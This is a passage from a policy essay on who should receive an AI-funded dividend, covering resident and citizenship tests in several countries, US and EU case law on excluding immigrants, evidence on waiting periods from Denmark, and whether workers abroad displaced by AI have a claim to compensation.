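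The reason for the payment supports this rule. If the payment exists to compensate people for the carbon price, a Turkish bricklayer's nationality is irrelevant, because he pays that price whenever he fills his van in Graz. The fruit picker might also have qualified, since seven months is more than 183 days, but he would have needed to register Austria as his main home.

Asylum seekers could also qualify, since they may stay legally while officials consider their claims. This became a national dispute in September 2022, when the year's payment was a flat €500 per adult. Laura Sachslehner, general secretary of the governing conservative party, resigned because her party accepted paying asylum seekers. The far-right Freedom Party renewed the dispute in May 2024, when it asked the government in a motion to end the bonus for asylum seekers, especially those in state care. The party called the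 bonus an additional "Pull-Faktor", meaning something that attracts migrants (Austrian Parliament, 2024).

That complaint is partly reasonable, because it is odd to compensate someone for the price of heating when they live in a state hostel and don't pay a heating bill. But students who live with their parents don't pay one either, and nobody proposed excluding them. The payment also seems unlikely to have influenced where many people sought asylum, since it was only a few hundred euros and arrived many months after they would have made that choice, though no one has measured this.

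The Klimabonus ended for everyone when an amendment limited it to 2022–2024 as part of the government's budget repairs, according to BMLUK's *Klimabonus*, a page from the responsible ministry. The carbon price stayed, and in January 2025 a speaker in the Austrian Parliament (2025) called this a broken promise because the government had presented the price and the bonus together. In June a defender of abolition told the Austrian Parliament (2025) that the payment had been badly targeted. Vienna.at's *Who the Abolition of the Climate Bonus Affects the Most* covers two studies which found that ending it without a replacement would hit poorer people hardest. Asylum seekers were well under 1 percent of recipients, so excluding them would have saved almost nothing.

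### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway's government may spend roughly the expected long-run return on its sovereign wealth fund, about 3 percent a year. The money goes into the ordinary budget rather than to individuals as checks, and it pays for about a fifth of public spending. Who benefits therefore depends on the rules of each service. People who live in the country legally and plan to stay for at least a year generally join the national insurance system, whatever their nationality. People without permission to stay can get emergency care and send their children to school. Norwegians who settle abroad usually lose most of their coverage.

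An arrangement like this avoids a single list of members. But residents cannot choose how to spend the money, and a healthy adult without children benefits much less than a family with a sick child.

### The cases side by side

| Payment | Who qualifies | Residents left out | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Full-year residents who intend to stay and are citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum; some prisoners lose out | 16 percent unpaid in 2024, for all reasons | $1,200 in 2026 | Many lawsuits; back payments for the wrongly convicted |
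| Macau | Holders of a resident card who spend 183 days there | About a sixth, mostly foreign workers | About $1,250 or $750 a year | Day count added in 2025 after complaints about absentees |
| Kuwait, 2011 | Citizens | About two-thirds | About $3,600, once | Protests by stateless people, mainly for other reasons |
| Saudi Arabia | Citizens below an income limit | About 40 percent as foreigners, plus better-off Saudis | Varies by household | Repeated extensions |
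| Iran, from 2010 | Citizens living in Iran | 3 or 4 percent, mostly Afghans | About $45 a month at first | Inflation wore the payment away; some Afghans left |
| Marshall Islands | Citizens living there | Very few | $216 in August 2026 | Payment fell and recovered; officials now check travel records |
| Norway | No cash; mostly legal residents, through services | Varies by service | None | The fund has kept growing |
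| Austria, 2022–2024 | Legal residents for 183 days | Probably a few percent | €145–290 for adults in 2024 | Abolished to save money |

These cases are fairly good evidence about which eligibility rules a government can administer. Austria paid about nine million people, mostly without an application, because it already had a register of where everyone lived. The United States has no such register, so adopting Austria's eligibility rule there would not produce the same results. Alaska has to require applications, and about a tenth of its residents don't apply.

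The cases are weak evidence about the effects of a citizenship or residence test, because governments chose their rules to suit their circumstances. Kuwait already reserved most benefits for citizens before 2011, so its later treatment of foreigners can't be attributed to that year's gift. The payments also ranged from a single gift to a monthly income, and the politics differed in each case. Eight cases that differ this much can't show whether paying foreigners makes a dividend unpopular. Even in Austria, which looks most like a warning against paying foreigners, the quarrel and the abolition of the payment had different causes.

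Macau and the Marshall Islands both recently tightened their rules for their own people living elsewhere. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an American drafter who worries mainly about including the nurse may find that voters object at least as much to including the teacher in Portugal.

For the United States, Alaska's list of statuses is a reasonable starting point. It covers people the government has allowed to settle and costs citizens little. It still excludes the roofer, even after fifteen years in the country, which is hard to reconcile with Carens's account of membership.

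### What US law allows

American states have much less freedom to exclude foreigners than Congress does. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court considered two state welfare rules. Arizona required non-citizens to have lived in the United States for fifteen years before they could receive a disability benefit, and Pennsylvania limited one of its programs to citizens. Carmen Richardson, a disabled woman from Mexico, had lived legally in Arizona for about thirteen years.

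The Court struck down both rules. It held that judges must examine a state's distinctions between citizens and foreigners as strictly as distinctions of race, and that saving money for citizens didn't justify the rules. Legal immigrants pay taxes too, so a state couldn't claim that the money belonged to citizens alone. The Court added that states may not interfere with federal immigration policy by making life harder for people Congress has admitted.

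A state could argue that an AI dividend is a share in something its citizens own rather than welfare, but this argument is probably weak. *Graham* left a little room for it, since the Court spoke about welfare and didn't settle every question about public property. But in 1948 the Court had already rejected California's claim that it could deny fishing licenses to Japanese residents because the state owned the fish. If California set up its own AI fund, it would take a serious legal risk if it refused to pay a nurse with a green card.

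Five years after *Graham*, in *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Court let Congress impose a restriction very similar to Arizona's. Congress had limited part of Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, to citizens and to permanent residents who had lived in the country for five years. The Court ruled unanimously against three older Cuban immigrants who had sued. It reasoned that because Congress controls immigration, it regularly makes rules for foreigners that "would be unacceptable if applied to citizens". Judges will accept such a rule unless it is wholly irrational.

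A federal AI dividend could therefore exclude the nurse, and the Constitution probably wouldn't prevent that. In 2025, Congress passed a tax law that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible child born from 2025 through 2028, but only if the child is a US citizen. The roofer's children would qualify if they were young enough.

Unless Congress specifies which immigrants can receive an AI dividend, the 1996 welfare reform may exclude many of them. It bars most foreigners without permanent status, refugee status or asylum from any "federal public benefit", a term that covers welfare, unemployment payments and similar help. If a court decided that the dividend was similar enough, the fruit picker and the roofer would not receive it. The same law bars people without permission to stay from most state benefits unless the state passes a law that clearly includes them.

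Congress has also tried to let states treat legal immigrants less generously than citizens, and judges disagree about whether it can. New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that the state still couldn't deny them state-funded medical coverage, but a federal appeals court allowed Colorado to end coverage for some of them in 2004. A state that wanted a citizens-only dividend would cite the Colorado case, though paying legal permanent residents too would be legally safer.

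### What EU law allows

A member state of the European Union can't simply reserve a dividend for its own nationals. EU citizens who work in another member state are entitled to "the same social and tax advantages as national workers". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads that phrase broadly. In 1975 it ruled that France had to give an Italian worker's widow the same rail discount card it gave large French families. On that reading, a yearly payment to all residents would almost certainly count as a social advantage too.

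The Court also rejects rules that never mention nationality but mainly hurt foreigners. In 2019 Austria began adjusting its family allowance to the cost of living in the country where the child lived. A Hungarian care worker in Vienna with children in Hungary received much less than an Austrian colleague, although she paid the same taxes and contributions. Austria argued that the lower amount bought just as much in Hungary.

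In June 2022 the Court ruled against Austria in *Commission v. Austria*. It reasoned that migrant workers help fund the benefit on the same terms as everyone else, so they must receive the same amount. It also noted that Austria didn't adjust the benefit for price differences between its own regions. This reasoning would make it difficult for an EU country to reduce an AI dividend for migrant workers' children on the grounds that they live somewhere cheaper.

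The protection is weaker for people who don't work. In 2014 the Court allowed Germany to refuse basic welfare to a Romanian woman who wasn't looking for a job and couldn't support herself. It is unclear whether that exception would cover a dividend, because a payment made regardless of income doesn't look much like poor relief. Non-EU citizens gain substantial rights to equal treatment once they obtain long-term resident status, which takes at least five years. Asylum seekers have a right to basic support while they wait for a decision, but not to every benefit that residents get, so Austria could probably have excluded them from the Klimabonus.

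Residence tests can also be challenged in law, because nationals pass them more easily. Nearly half of Luxembourg's workers commute from France, Germany and Belgium. In 2013 the Court ruled that Luxembourg had gone too far by refusing student grants to all children of these workers who lived across the border. If Luxembourg paid an AI dividend only to residents, a French bank clerk who had paid Luxembourg taxes for twenty years would have a plausible case, and the government would have to give a reason for excluding her other than where she lives.

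## Setting a waiting period for newcomers

A residence test does not settle how soon after arriving a newcomer gets paid. The usual argument for a waiting period is that an unconditional payment might attract migrants who come for the money.

After a European friend told him that basic income was a good idea but that its supporters would accept a "Fortress Europe" to make it work, the philosopher Michael Howard wondered whether a basic income in the United States would also mean harsher treatment of immigrants (*Basic Income and Migration Policy*, 2004). The published version (Howard 2006) describes a dilemma for people who care about equality worldwide. They tend to favor both a generous payment to all residents and open borders, but if the payment attracts migrants, there will be pressure to tighten the borders or to pay only citizens.

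Van Parijs and Vanderborght see a similar conflict between generosity to a country's own poor and hospitality to strangers, and they reluctantly accept limits on immigration. Howard suggests sending money abroad as a partial solution. If a regional or global basic income made poor countries less poor, fewer people would need to move, and the case for open borders would be weaker. In *A Carrot, Not a Stick*, Glover and Howard (2014) consider a basic income as part of US immigration policy.

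A waiting period is a cheaper compromise because it lets people in but delays their payments. Its value depends on how many people the payment would attract and how the delay affects those who come anyway. The best evidence on both comes from Denmark.

### What Denmark's cuts did to immigration

In July 2002 Denmark reduced welfare benefits for new immigrants from outside the European Union and four associated countries. Married couples with children lost the most, about half their benefits. The scheme was in effect a seven-year waiting period with partial payment, because newcomers had to live in Denmark that long before they could get the full amount. A center-left government repealed it in 2012, and a center-right government brought it back in 2015.

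Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2019), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, compared immigration from outside the EU with immigration from inside it, which the scheme didn't affect. After adjusting for long-run trends, they found that the two moved together for twenty years, then diverged sharply after 2002. At its full effect, the scheme reduced net immigration (arrivals minus departures) by about 5,000 people a year, or 3.7 percent of the non-EU immigrants already living in Denmark. After the repeal, immigration took four years to return to its earlier trend.

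Fewer people came as refugees or to join family. Immigration for work or study didn't fall. People with those permits couldn't claim the benefits anyway, so this suggests that the scheme caused the drop. Agersnap and colleagues think the scheme changed where people went rather than whether they left home. An Afghan refugee is unlikely to stay in Afghanistan because of Danish welfare rates, but might choose Sweden over Denmark.

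The published version of the study, Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2020), estimates the elasticity of migration at 1.3, meaning a 10 percent cut in benefits reduces net immigration by about 13 percent. Adema (2026), in a comment also titled *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, argues that this estimate is far too high.

One of Adema's objections is to how the study counted immigrants. Denmark had also just banned most marriage-based immigration by couples under 24. To keep that ban from distorting the results, Agersnap and colleagues measured immigration by how much the number of immigrants aged 30 or over grew each year. But that number also grows whenever an immigrant who already lives in Denmark turns 30. When Adema used recorded arrivals and departures instead, the estimated average shortfall for 2002 to 2011 was 1,900 people a year rather than 3,900.

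Denmark also made asylum and family reunification harder to get in 2002, so some of the remaining fall probably had nothing to do with benefits. Adema re-estimated the effect by tracking where in Europe migrants from each country of origin went. Arrivals in Denmark were 34 percent lower than expected after the 2002 cut, but they did not rise significantly when benefits went back up in 2012. The overall elasticity of arrivals with respect to benefits was 0.28, too small to distinguish from zero. For asylum applications it was 0.77, although the 2015 refugee crisis makes that figure very uncertain.

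The objection about people turning 30 seems right, and correcting for it removes about half of the original effect. Benefits may still influence where some refugees apply for asylum, but 1.3 is probably much too high for migrants in general.

### What the cuts did to people who came anyway

In *Refugee Benefit Cuts* (2024), Dustmann, Landersø and Andersen studied refugees who were mostly already in Denmark when the government announced the benefit cut. Officials took 15 months on average to decide an asylum case, and the new rates took effect only four months after the government proposed them. Whether a refugee got residency just before or just after July 1, 2002 was therefore close to random. Refugees approved after that date received about 40 percent less in benefits.

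The lower benefits pushed some people into work. In the first full year after approval, the employment rate rose from 10.3 to 19.5 percent. But the gain shrank to about 4 percentage points in years three to five and then disappeared. It lasted longer in towns where employers needed unskilled workers. Men accounted for most of the early gain, while many women left the labor force, partly because a husband's earnings reduced his wife's benefits.

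The cut also made many refugees very poor. The share living on less than $750 a month in the first year rose from 9 percent to 56 percent. Among parents aged 18 to 45, the share convicted of a crime committed in that year rose from 1.8 percent to about 4 percent. Most of the increase was in supermarket theft, and women's convictions rose the most.

Their children were still affected almost two decades later. In *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts on Children and Adolescents*, Dustmann, Landersø and Andersen (2024) found that children who were of school age when their parents got residency completed almost 0.6 fewer years of education. Younger children were less likely to attend preschool and later got lower grades. Among those who were 14 to 18, the share convicted of a crime committed within five years rose from 16 to 28 percent, according to a summary of both papers by Dustmann, Andersen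 and Landersø (2024), *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts for Refugees*.

They calculated that the reform produced a short-run gain of about $2,500 per family because more adults worked, so a government that evaluated it after two years would have judged it a success. After 15 or 16 years, the children's lower earnings and the extra crime had turned that gain into a loss of about $12,000.

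### American states and Alaska

The United States offers a different test, because welfare payments vary between states. The economist George Borjas argued in 1999 that immigrants should respond to these differences more than natives do. Someone born in Texas has to give up a home and a job to move to California for higher benefits, but an immigrant is already moving and can choose California with little extra difficulty. Borjas found that immigrants on welfare were concentrated in states with high benefits.

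But those states may also have had more jobs, or more relatives who could help. In 2005 Neeraj Kaushal used the 1996 welfare law for a better test, since some states paid for replacement programs for new immigrants and others didn't. The difference had little effect on where newly arrived, low-skilled unmarried women settled. Agersnap and colleagues note that estimates from American states vary widely and that researchers haven't reached a consensus.

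Alaska's dividend is the closest model for an AI dividend, but nobody seems to have properly measured whether it draws people into the state. *What We Know About the Effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Alaska Business, 2019) reports that economist Mouhcine Guettabi listed migration among the effects that researchers need to understand better.

Two studies look at moves within Alaska. *Effects of Transfer Income on Migration and Rural Unemployment* found that larger dividends were associated with more moves from remote villages to cities such as Anchorage. *A Spatial Panel Analysis of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend’s Role*, which covers moves between boroughs from 2001 to 2023, found no conclusive relationship. Neither can show whether the dividend attracts outsiders. An Alaskan gets the same check in a village as in Anchorage, so any effect the dividend has on these moves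 probably comes from helping people pay for them.

The state's records lack some of the data such a study would need. Officials track migration partly through dividend applications, which miss newcomers until they qualify, as the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Alaska Migration Data* explains. Alaska Economic Trends (2022) adds that some people arrive and leave without ever applying. Still, more people left Alaska for other states than arrived from them in every year from 2013 to 2021, so the dividend can't be a very strong reason to move there.

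### How much of this applies to $1,000 a year

A dividend of $1,000 a year is about $83 a month, while Denmark's scheme cut benefits by up to $800 a month. Even the higher Danish estimate implies that $83 a month would have a small effect on immigration. Agersnap and colleagues found that each extra $100 a month raised yearly net immigration by 0.44 percent of the number of immigrants already there, so $83 a month would have added about 500 people a year in Denmark. Adema's figures imply a smaller increase.

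The effect would probably be weaker still in the United States. Danish benefits were nearly the whole income of a newly arrived refugee, whereas $1,000 a year is small compared with what most migrants gain in wages by moving to the United States. Congress also caps most kinds of green card, so if the dividend made more people want one, the main result would be a longer queue. The effect could be larger for asylum seekers, who are not capped, and for big families, since a couple with four children would receive $6,000 a year if children got full shares.

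The harm from waiting would also be smaller. A refugee in the Danish study lost almost $9,800 in benefits in the first year, about ten times the dividend, so the study is not a good reason to expect a large rise in shoplifting when newcomers miss a $1,000 check. The Danish results matter more if newcomers already have no other help, or if AI profits eventually support a dividend large enough to live on.

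The gain in employment probably wouldn't carry over at all. Refugees in Denmark lost most or all of their benefits as they earned money, so lower benefits made work more worthwhile. People would keep an unconditional dividend when they found a job. Withholding it makes a newcomer poorer by the same amount whether or not she works, so it doesn't change how much she gains by working.

A larger payment would change this. At $10,000 a year, the dividend would be worth about as much per month as the largest Danish cut, so its attraction to newcomers and the harm of making them wait would both deserve much more weight.

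### The five-year wait in American law

Under a 1996 welfare law, the United States already makes most people who get a green card wait five years before they can receive "federal means-tested public benefits", which include Medicaid, food stamps and cash aid for poor families. The law exempted refugees, people granted asylum and veterans. Congress later removed the wait for immigrant children who need food stamps and let states remove it for children and pregnant women who need Medicaid.

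A universal dividend has no income test, so this five-year bar probably wouldn't apply unless Congress extended it. The nurse in Houston would be unaffected either way, because she has held a green card for six years. The five years generally start only when a person obtains permanent residence or a similar status. An engineer who had worked in Seattle for ten years on temporary visas would still have to wait five years after getting her green card, and the waiting period would never start for the roofer in Atlanta.

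Congress tightened these rules in the July 2025 tax law that also created investment accounts for newborn citizens. The law ended food stamps for most refugees and people with asylum until they get green cards. A similar restriction on Medicaid took effect in October 2026. Certain Cubans and Haitians remain eligible for both programs, as do people from the Marshall Islands and two other Pacific countries.

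In November 2025, the Treasury announced that it would treat the refundable part of several tax credits as a "federal public benefit", starting with the 2026 tax year. A refundable credit can produce a payment even for someone who owes no tax. The change would deny those payments to many people who have work permits but no permanent status. The government sent out the pandemic checks as refundable credits, so a drafter who copied that method for an AI dividend could exclude the same people by accident.

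### Why a state can't pay by length of residence

Alaska's first dividend plan, passed in 1980, would have paid every adult $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959. Someone who had lived there the whole time would have received $1,050, and someone who had arrived a year earlier would have received $50. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

Alaska argued that the plan encouraged people to stay and gave them a reason to want the fund managed prudently. The Supreme Court replied in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) that neither aim required paying people extra for years they had lived in Alaska before the fund existed. Alaska also argued that long-time residents deserved a reward for their past contributions. The Court held that this wasn't a legitimate reason, because the same reasoning would let a state charge newcomers more for university or sort citizens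 into "expanding numbers of permanent classes". Alaska switched to equal payments and sent out the first checks, of $1,000 each, later that year.

Temporarily paying newcomers less can be illegal too. In the 1990s, California limited new residents' welfare for their first year to what their previous state would have paid. A family of three from Louisiana would have received $190 a month instead of $641. In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because American citizens who settle in a new state have a right to the same treatment as those already there. Congress had expressly permitted such rules in the 1996 welfare law, but the Court held that Congress can't authorize a state to violate the Fourteenth Amendment.

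Alaska's present wait has survived both rulings. The rules require a full calendar year of residence, but the wait for a check is longer because the state usually pays in October of the following year. Someone who arrives on January 1 waits about 21 months, and someone who arrives on January 2 waits about 33. One defense of a wait for cash is that people can easily take a yearly check with them when they leave. *Saenz* itself distinguished benefits that people can collect and take away, such as a divorce or a degree, from welfare that a family spends where it lives.

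Congress has more freedom when the newcomers are foreigners. *Zobel* and *Saenz* protect Americans who move between states, but foreigners have no similar right to enter the United States. Congress can make them wait because it controls immigration, and *Mathews v. Diaz* upheld such a wait for Medicare. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection binds states directly, so a state that made only immigrants wait would face the objection in *Graham v. Richardson*. If it also paid Americans from other states less, it would face the objection in *Zobel*.

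Congress has less freedom to make citizens wait. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the Court struck down one-year waits for welfare in two states and in Washington, D.C., where Congress had approved the rule. It isn't clear whether Congress could make the teacher in Portugal wait if she moved back to Ohio, because these cases concerned moves within the country.

### Three ways to treat the first five years

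Suppose Congress sets the dividend at $1,000 a year per person. A newcomer could receive the full amount from the start, nothing for five years, or a share that rises from 20 percent in the first year to 100 percent in the fifth.

| Year | Full payment at once | Five-year bar | Rising share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $200 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $0 | $400 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $0 | $600 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $0 | $800 |
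| 5 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Total | $5,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

Limiting payments to newcomers would save other residents little. If a million newcomers begin the waiting period each year and all of them stay, five million people are in their first five years at any time. Paying them in full would cost $5 billion a year, and paying them the rising share would cost $3 billion. Divided among the other 337 million residents, the savings would be about $15 each a year under the bar and about $6 under the rising share.

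Full payment is the simplest option to run, since officials only need to check that a person qualifies now. It also fits the grounds for sharing that don't depend on how long someone has lived in the country. Newcomers live under American law from their first day, and they bear any risks from AI as much as their neighbors do. In Boston Review, the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure argues that basic income should be a right of residency, not of citizenship. Her view favors full payment but doesn't rule out a short wait. The main drawback is that someone can stay for a year, collect $1,000 and leave, though requiring a full year of residence first would prevent most such cases.

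The five-year bar gives migrants the least reason to come for the money, and agencies already know how to apply one. It also roughly matches how long most green-card holders must wait to apply for citizenship, so Congress could defend it as a single period of probation. But it treats someone who has worked and paid taxes for four years like someone who has just arrived. An essay in Public Seminar also objects that in a society where most people no longer need to work, recent migrants would be left without a basic income. They would have to take whatever jobs remained, while their neighbors could afford to refuse them. A $1,000 dividend would not let anyone refuse a job, so this objection applies to much larger payments.

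The rising share more closely fits Carens's view that people's claims on a society grow the longer they live there. It also limits what short-term residents can collect, since someone who left after two years would have received $600, compared with $2,000 under full payment. BIEN, a network of people who study and support basic income, describes a similar plan by a writer named Spafford, in which an immigrant's payment starts at zero and grows each year. Because that seemed unfair to immigrants, Spafford would apply the same schedule to citizens from the age of 18. An 18-year-old from Ohio would then receive the same payments as someone from Manila who arrived on her 18th birthday.

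Spafford's version avoids the charge of discrimination but withholds money from millions of young citizens to solve a problem about immigration. Giving only immigrants a share that rises over time resembles Alaska's rejected plan, since payments grow with years of residence. Unlike in Alaska's plan, the gap would close after five years, and Congress, not a state, would set the terms for foreigners.

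At $1,000 a year, the evidence only weakly supports a five-year bar. The payment would probably attract few people, and the bar would save each of the other residents about 29 cents a week. A one-year wait or a share that rises over time would deal with short stays while withholding less from newcomers. If the dividend later grew to $10,000, a rising share would be easier to defend than a full bar, because it would reduce the attraction without denying families any payment for five years. Congress could also pay children in full from the start, as it already does with food stamps, since the worst long-term effects in Denmark fell on children, who hadn't chosen to move.

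## Deciding whether foreign workers displaced by AI have a claim

The call-center agent in Manila doesn't plan to move to the United States, so she can't qualify for a share by living there through a waiting period. Her claim is instead that she lost her job to AI. To support it, she has to show that her earnings fell, that AI caused the fall, and that the people who profited therefore owe her something. Much of the writing about AI and poorer countries counts jobs that AI could affect rather than people who have lost earnings.

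### Jobs AI could do and earnings people have lost

Researchers estimate a job's exposure to AI by listing its tasks and judging how well AI could do each one. In the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, exposure can mean that AI takes over tasks, makes the worker more productive, or changes the job's mix of tasks. A high exposure score therefore doesn't mean the worker will be fired.

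The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is the fullest study of poorer countries so far. According to the bank's announcement, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. AI could noticeably raise productivity in another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). The report's foreword instead puts the share of jobs at risk of automation at less than a tenth in developing economies and more than a third in rich ones, presumably because it defines the risk more broadly.

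Averages like these hide large differences between countries. The *Global Automation Atlas* estimates that the exposed share of tasks runs from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. IMF economists estimated in 2025 that about a third of jobs in the Philippines were highly exposed, and that roughly 14 percent of workers there were in jobs where AI was more likely to replace them than help them. The agent is probably one of those workers, but the estimate can't show that she has lost any income.

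Measured losses are harder to find. The association of Philippine outsourcing firms counted about 1.82 million jobs in 2024 and expected about 1.9 million in 2025. That growth is slower than the year before, but the industry is still adding jobs, so many agents who lost one could presumably find another at a different firm. These totals don't measure pay cuts, however, or the hiring that firms would have done without AI.

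Some of the best evidence on AI in call centers comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved by about 30 percent. If the number of calls had stayed the same, the company would have needed 13 percent fewer agents. But a company that handles calls more cheaply may win more of them, so higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. The assistant only suggested replies, whereas newer systems can handle whole calls.

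India's technology industry association estimated that the industry added 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, for a total of 5.8 million. But the workforce at Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT firm, fell by almost 20,000, about 3 percent, between July and September 2025.

Online freelancers have the clearest measured losses. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short projects. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in writing and similar work got 2 percent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less exposed fields, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. In a 2025 study, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that the number of ads for freelance work that AI could easily automate fell by 21 percent within eight months, compared with ads for work it couldn't.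 Neither study separates losses by workers' country. Both measured the effect of early chatbots, so losses are probably larger now.

The World Bank judged in August 2026 that AI was not yet replacing large numbers of jobs in most developing countries, though it saw growing pressure on countries that depend on call centers and back-office work. That seems about right on the evidence. A displacement fund set up today would have fairly few genuine claimants, concentrated in a small number of occupations and countries.

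### Showing that AI was the cause

Employers' explanations of job cuts don't help much in determining whether AI caused them. When Tata Consultancy Services announced about 12,000 cuts in July 2025, its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and said AI was not the reason. New York State added a box to its layoff form that year for employers to tick if automation had played a part, and in the first months no employer ticked it on any of several hundred notices. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, boasted in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, but in 2025 it started hiring people for customer service again. Companies have reasons to understate AI's role on a government form and to overstate it to investors. A fund that charged employers for each displaced worker would give them another reason to deny that AI was the cause.

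Philippine law already has a category for workers dismissed because their employer installed "labor-saving devices." The employer must notify the labor department a month ahead and pay at least one month's wages for each year of service. The agent may not fit this category, because her employer probably installed nothing. Her American client bought an AI system and ended its contract with her employer, which could then report that it was cutting staff to prevent losses. Reporting that reason can halve the severance it owes, and her paperwork would not show that AI was involved.

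Economists can detect AI's effect on a whole occupation by comparing it with other occupations. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu used 285 million US job ads to compare occupations that AI could easily replace with occupations that were equally exposed but harder to replace. After ChatGPT's release, ads for the more replaceable jobs fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the others. The gap was 6 percent in the first year and 18 percent by the third.

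Evidence from South Asia is similar. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports that the share of job ads related to AI rose from 2.9 to 6.5 percent between January 2023 and March 2025. The regional study behind it found that ads for the jobs most vulnerable to replacement by AI fell by about 20 percent relative to other ads. Job ads don't measure earnings, however, and a drop in ads mostly hurts people looking for their first job, who have no previous wage to compare with.

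Evidence about an occupation also doesn't show which individuals AI displaced. Suppose 1,000 agents at a group of call centers lose their jobs in a normal year, and 1,500 lose them in the year after the centers adopt AI. If nothing else has changed, AI caused 500 of the losses, and the chance that it caused any one agent's loss is one in three. If officials require claimants to show that AI more likely than not caused their loss, all 1,500 claims fail, including the 500 that are correct. Officials could instead pay everyone a third of their loss. Total payments would then match the total harm from AI, but 1,000 people would get money they weren't owed and the other 500 would get only a third of what they were owed.

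### Who gained from the lost job

Others may gain more from a worker's displacement than the AI company, which is the obvious party to charge. Suppose an American retailer pays a Manila contractor $25,000 a year for one agent's work, and the agent gets $6,000 of that. The retailer then replaces her with an AI service that costs $5,000 a year. It saves $20,000 a year, though competition may force it to pass much of that on to shoppers. The AI company receives $5,000, which must also cover the cost of running the system. A fund that holds shares in AI companies would therefore collect a part, perhaps a small part, of what other people gained from her loss.

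The retailer may have created her job by closing a call center in Ohio, and nobody thought she owed the Ohio workers anything. If moving work to a cheaper place creates no obligation to the workers who lose it, it isn't obvious why automating it would. The moral case for compensation is stronger if AI also takes the jobs she would move to next, but the Philippine figures don't show that so far.

If workers displaced by AI are owed a debt, a foreign worker is owed it as much as an American in the same position, because a retailer that replaces both with AI makes the same kind of saving from each. Someone who supports paying displaced Americans out of AI profits because AI displaced them needs a further reason, such as membership in the same political community, to exclude the foreign worker.

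### Growth that never arrives

The largest losses in poorer countries may fall on people who never held a job that AI replaced. In their 2021 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz warned that automation could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy over the past half century. Many of those countries grew by exporting products that take a lot of labor to make, because their labor was cheap. If machines do the same work for less, these countries lose that advantage, the prices of their exports fall relative to those of their imports, and the profits go to the few countries where the machines' owners live. In a plain-language version, INET's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, they added that there was no guarantee prosperity would keep spreading.

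Others have since applied this argument to office work. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* warns of "premature deprofessionalization", in which a country stops gaining good white-collar jobs while it is still fairly poor. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* points out that call centers were supposed to be the alternative for countries where factories no longer hire many people. It adds that poorer countries have weaker safety nets for workers who lose out.

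A second line of research concerns how much of AI's growth will reach poorer countries. Eugenio Cerutti and other IMF economists modeled this in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025). They assumed that a country's gains depend on how much of its economy is in industries exposed to AI, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. In their model, AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access narrowed the gap but did not close it.

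The economist Daniel Björkegren attributes the gap to the small share of office workers in poorer countries. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, he notes that skilled knowledge workers make up 41 percent of the workforce in high-income countries and less than 10 percent in low- and middle-income ones. Companies are adding AI to existing jobs, so countries with few knowledge workers have fewer places to use it. If all workers initially produced the same amount and AI made each knowledge worker 20 percent more productive, output would rise by about 8 percent in the rich country and less than 2 percent in the poor one. Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) have since modeled the question formally in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, also cite the shortage of knowledge-intensive services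 as a reason poorer countries may benefit less.

The gaps are much larger if AI eventually automates almost everything. In *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Rafael Proenca assumes that rich countries take about 15 years to automate as far as they can, and that a fully automated economy grows about 18 percent a year. In his central scenario, the delay in adopting AI leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

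If incomes grow at a rate g, a country that is L years behind has 1/(1 + g)^L of the income it would have had without the delay. A ten-year delay leaves it with 82 percent of that income when growth is 2 percent a year, and 19 percent when growth is 18 percent. Proenca's result therefore depends heavily on 18 percent growth, which no country has sustained for long, and he says elsewhere that he isn't predicting that AI will be so transformative.

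None of this helps the agent prove displacement, and it hardly helps the farmer in Malawi. In most of these models, poorer countries grow more slowly than rich ones, or more slowly than they might have. People in those countries may still earn more each year. Calling the difference a loss requires saying what income they were entitled to expect, and there is no agreed answer. Lost growth is a decent reason for rich countries to worry about poor ones, but any claim based on it belongs to a whole population.

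### The case that poorer countries will gain

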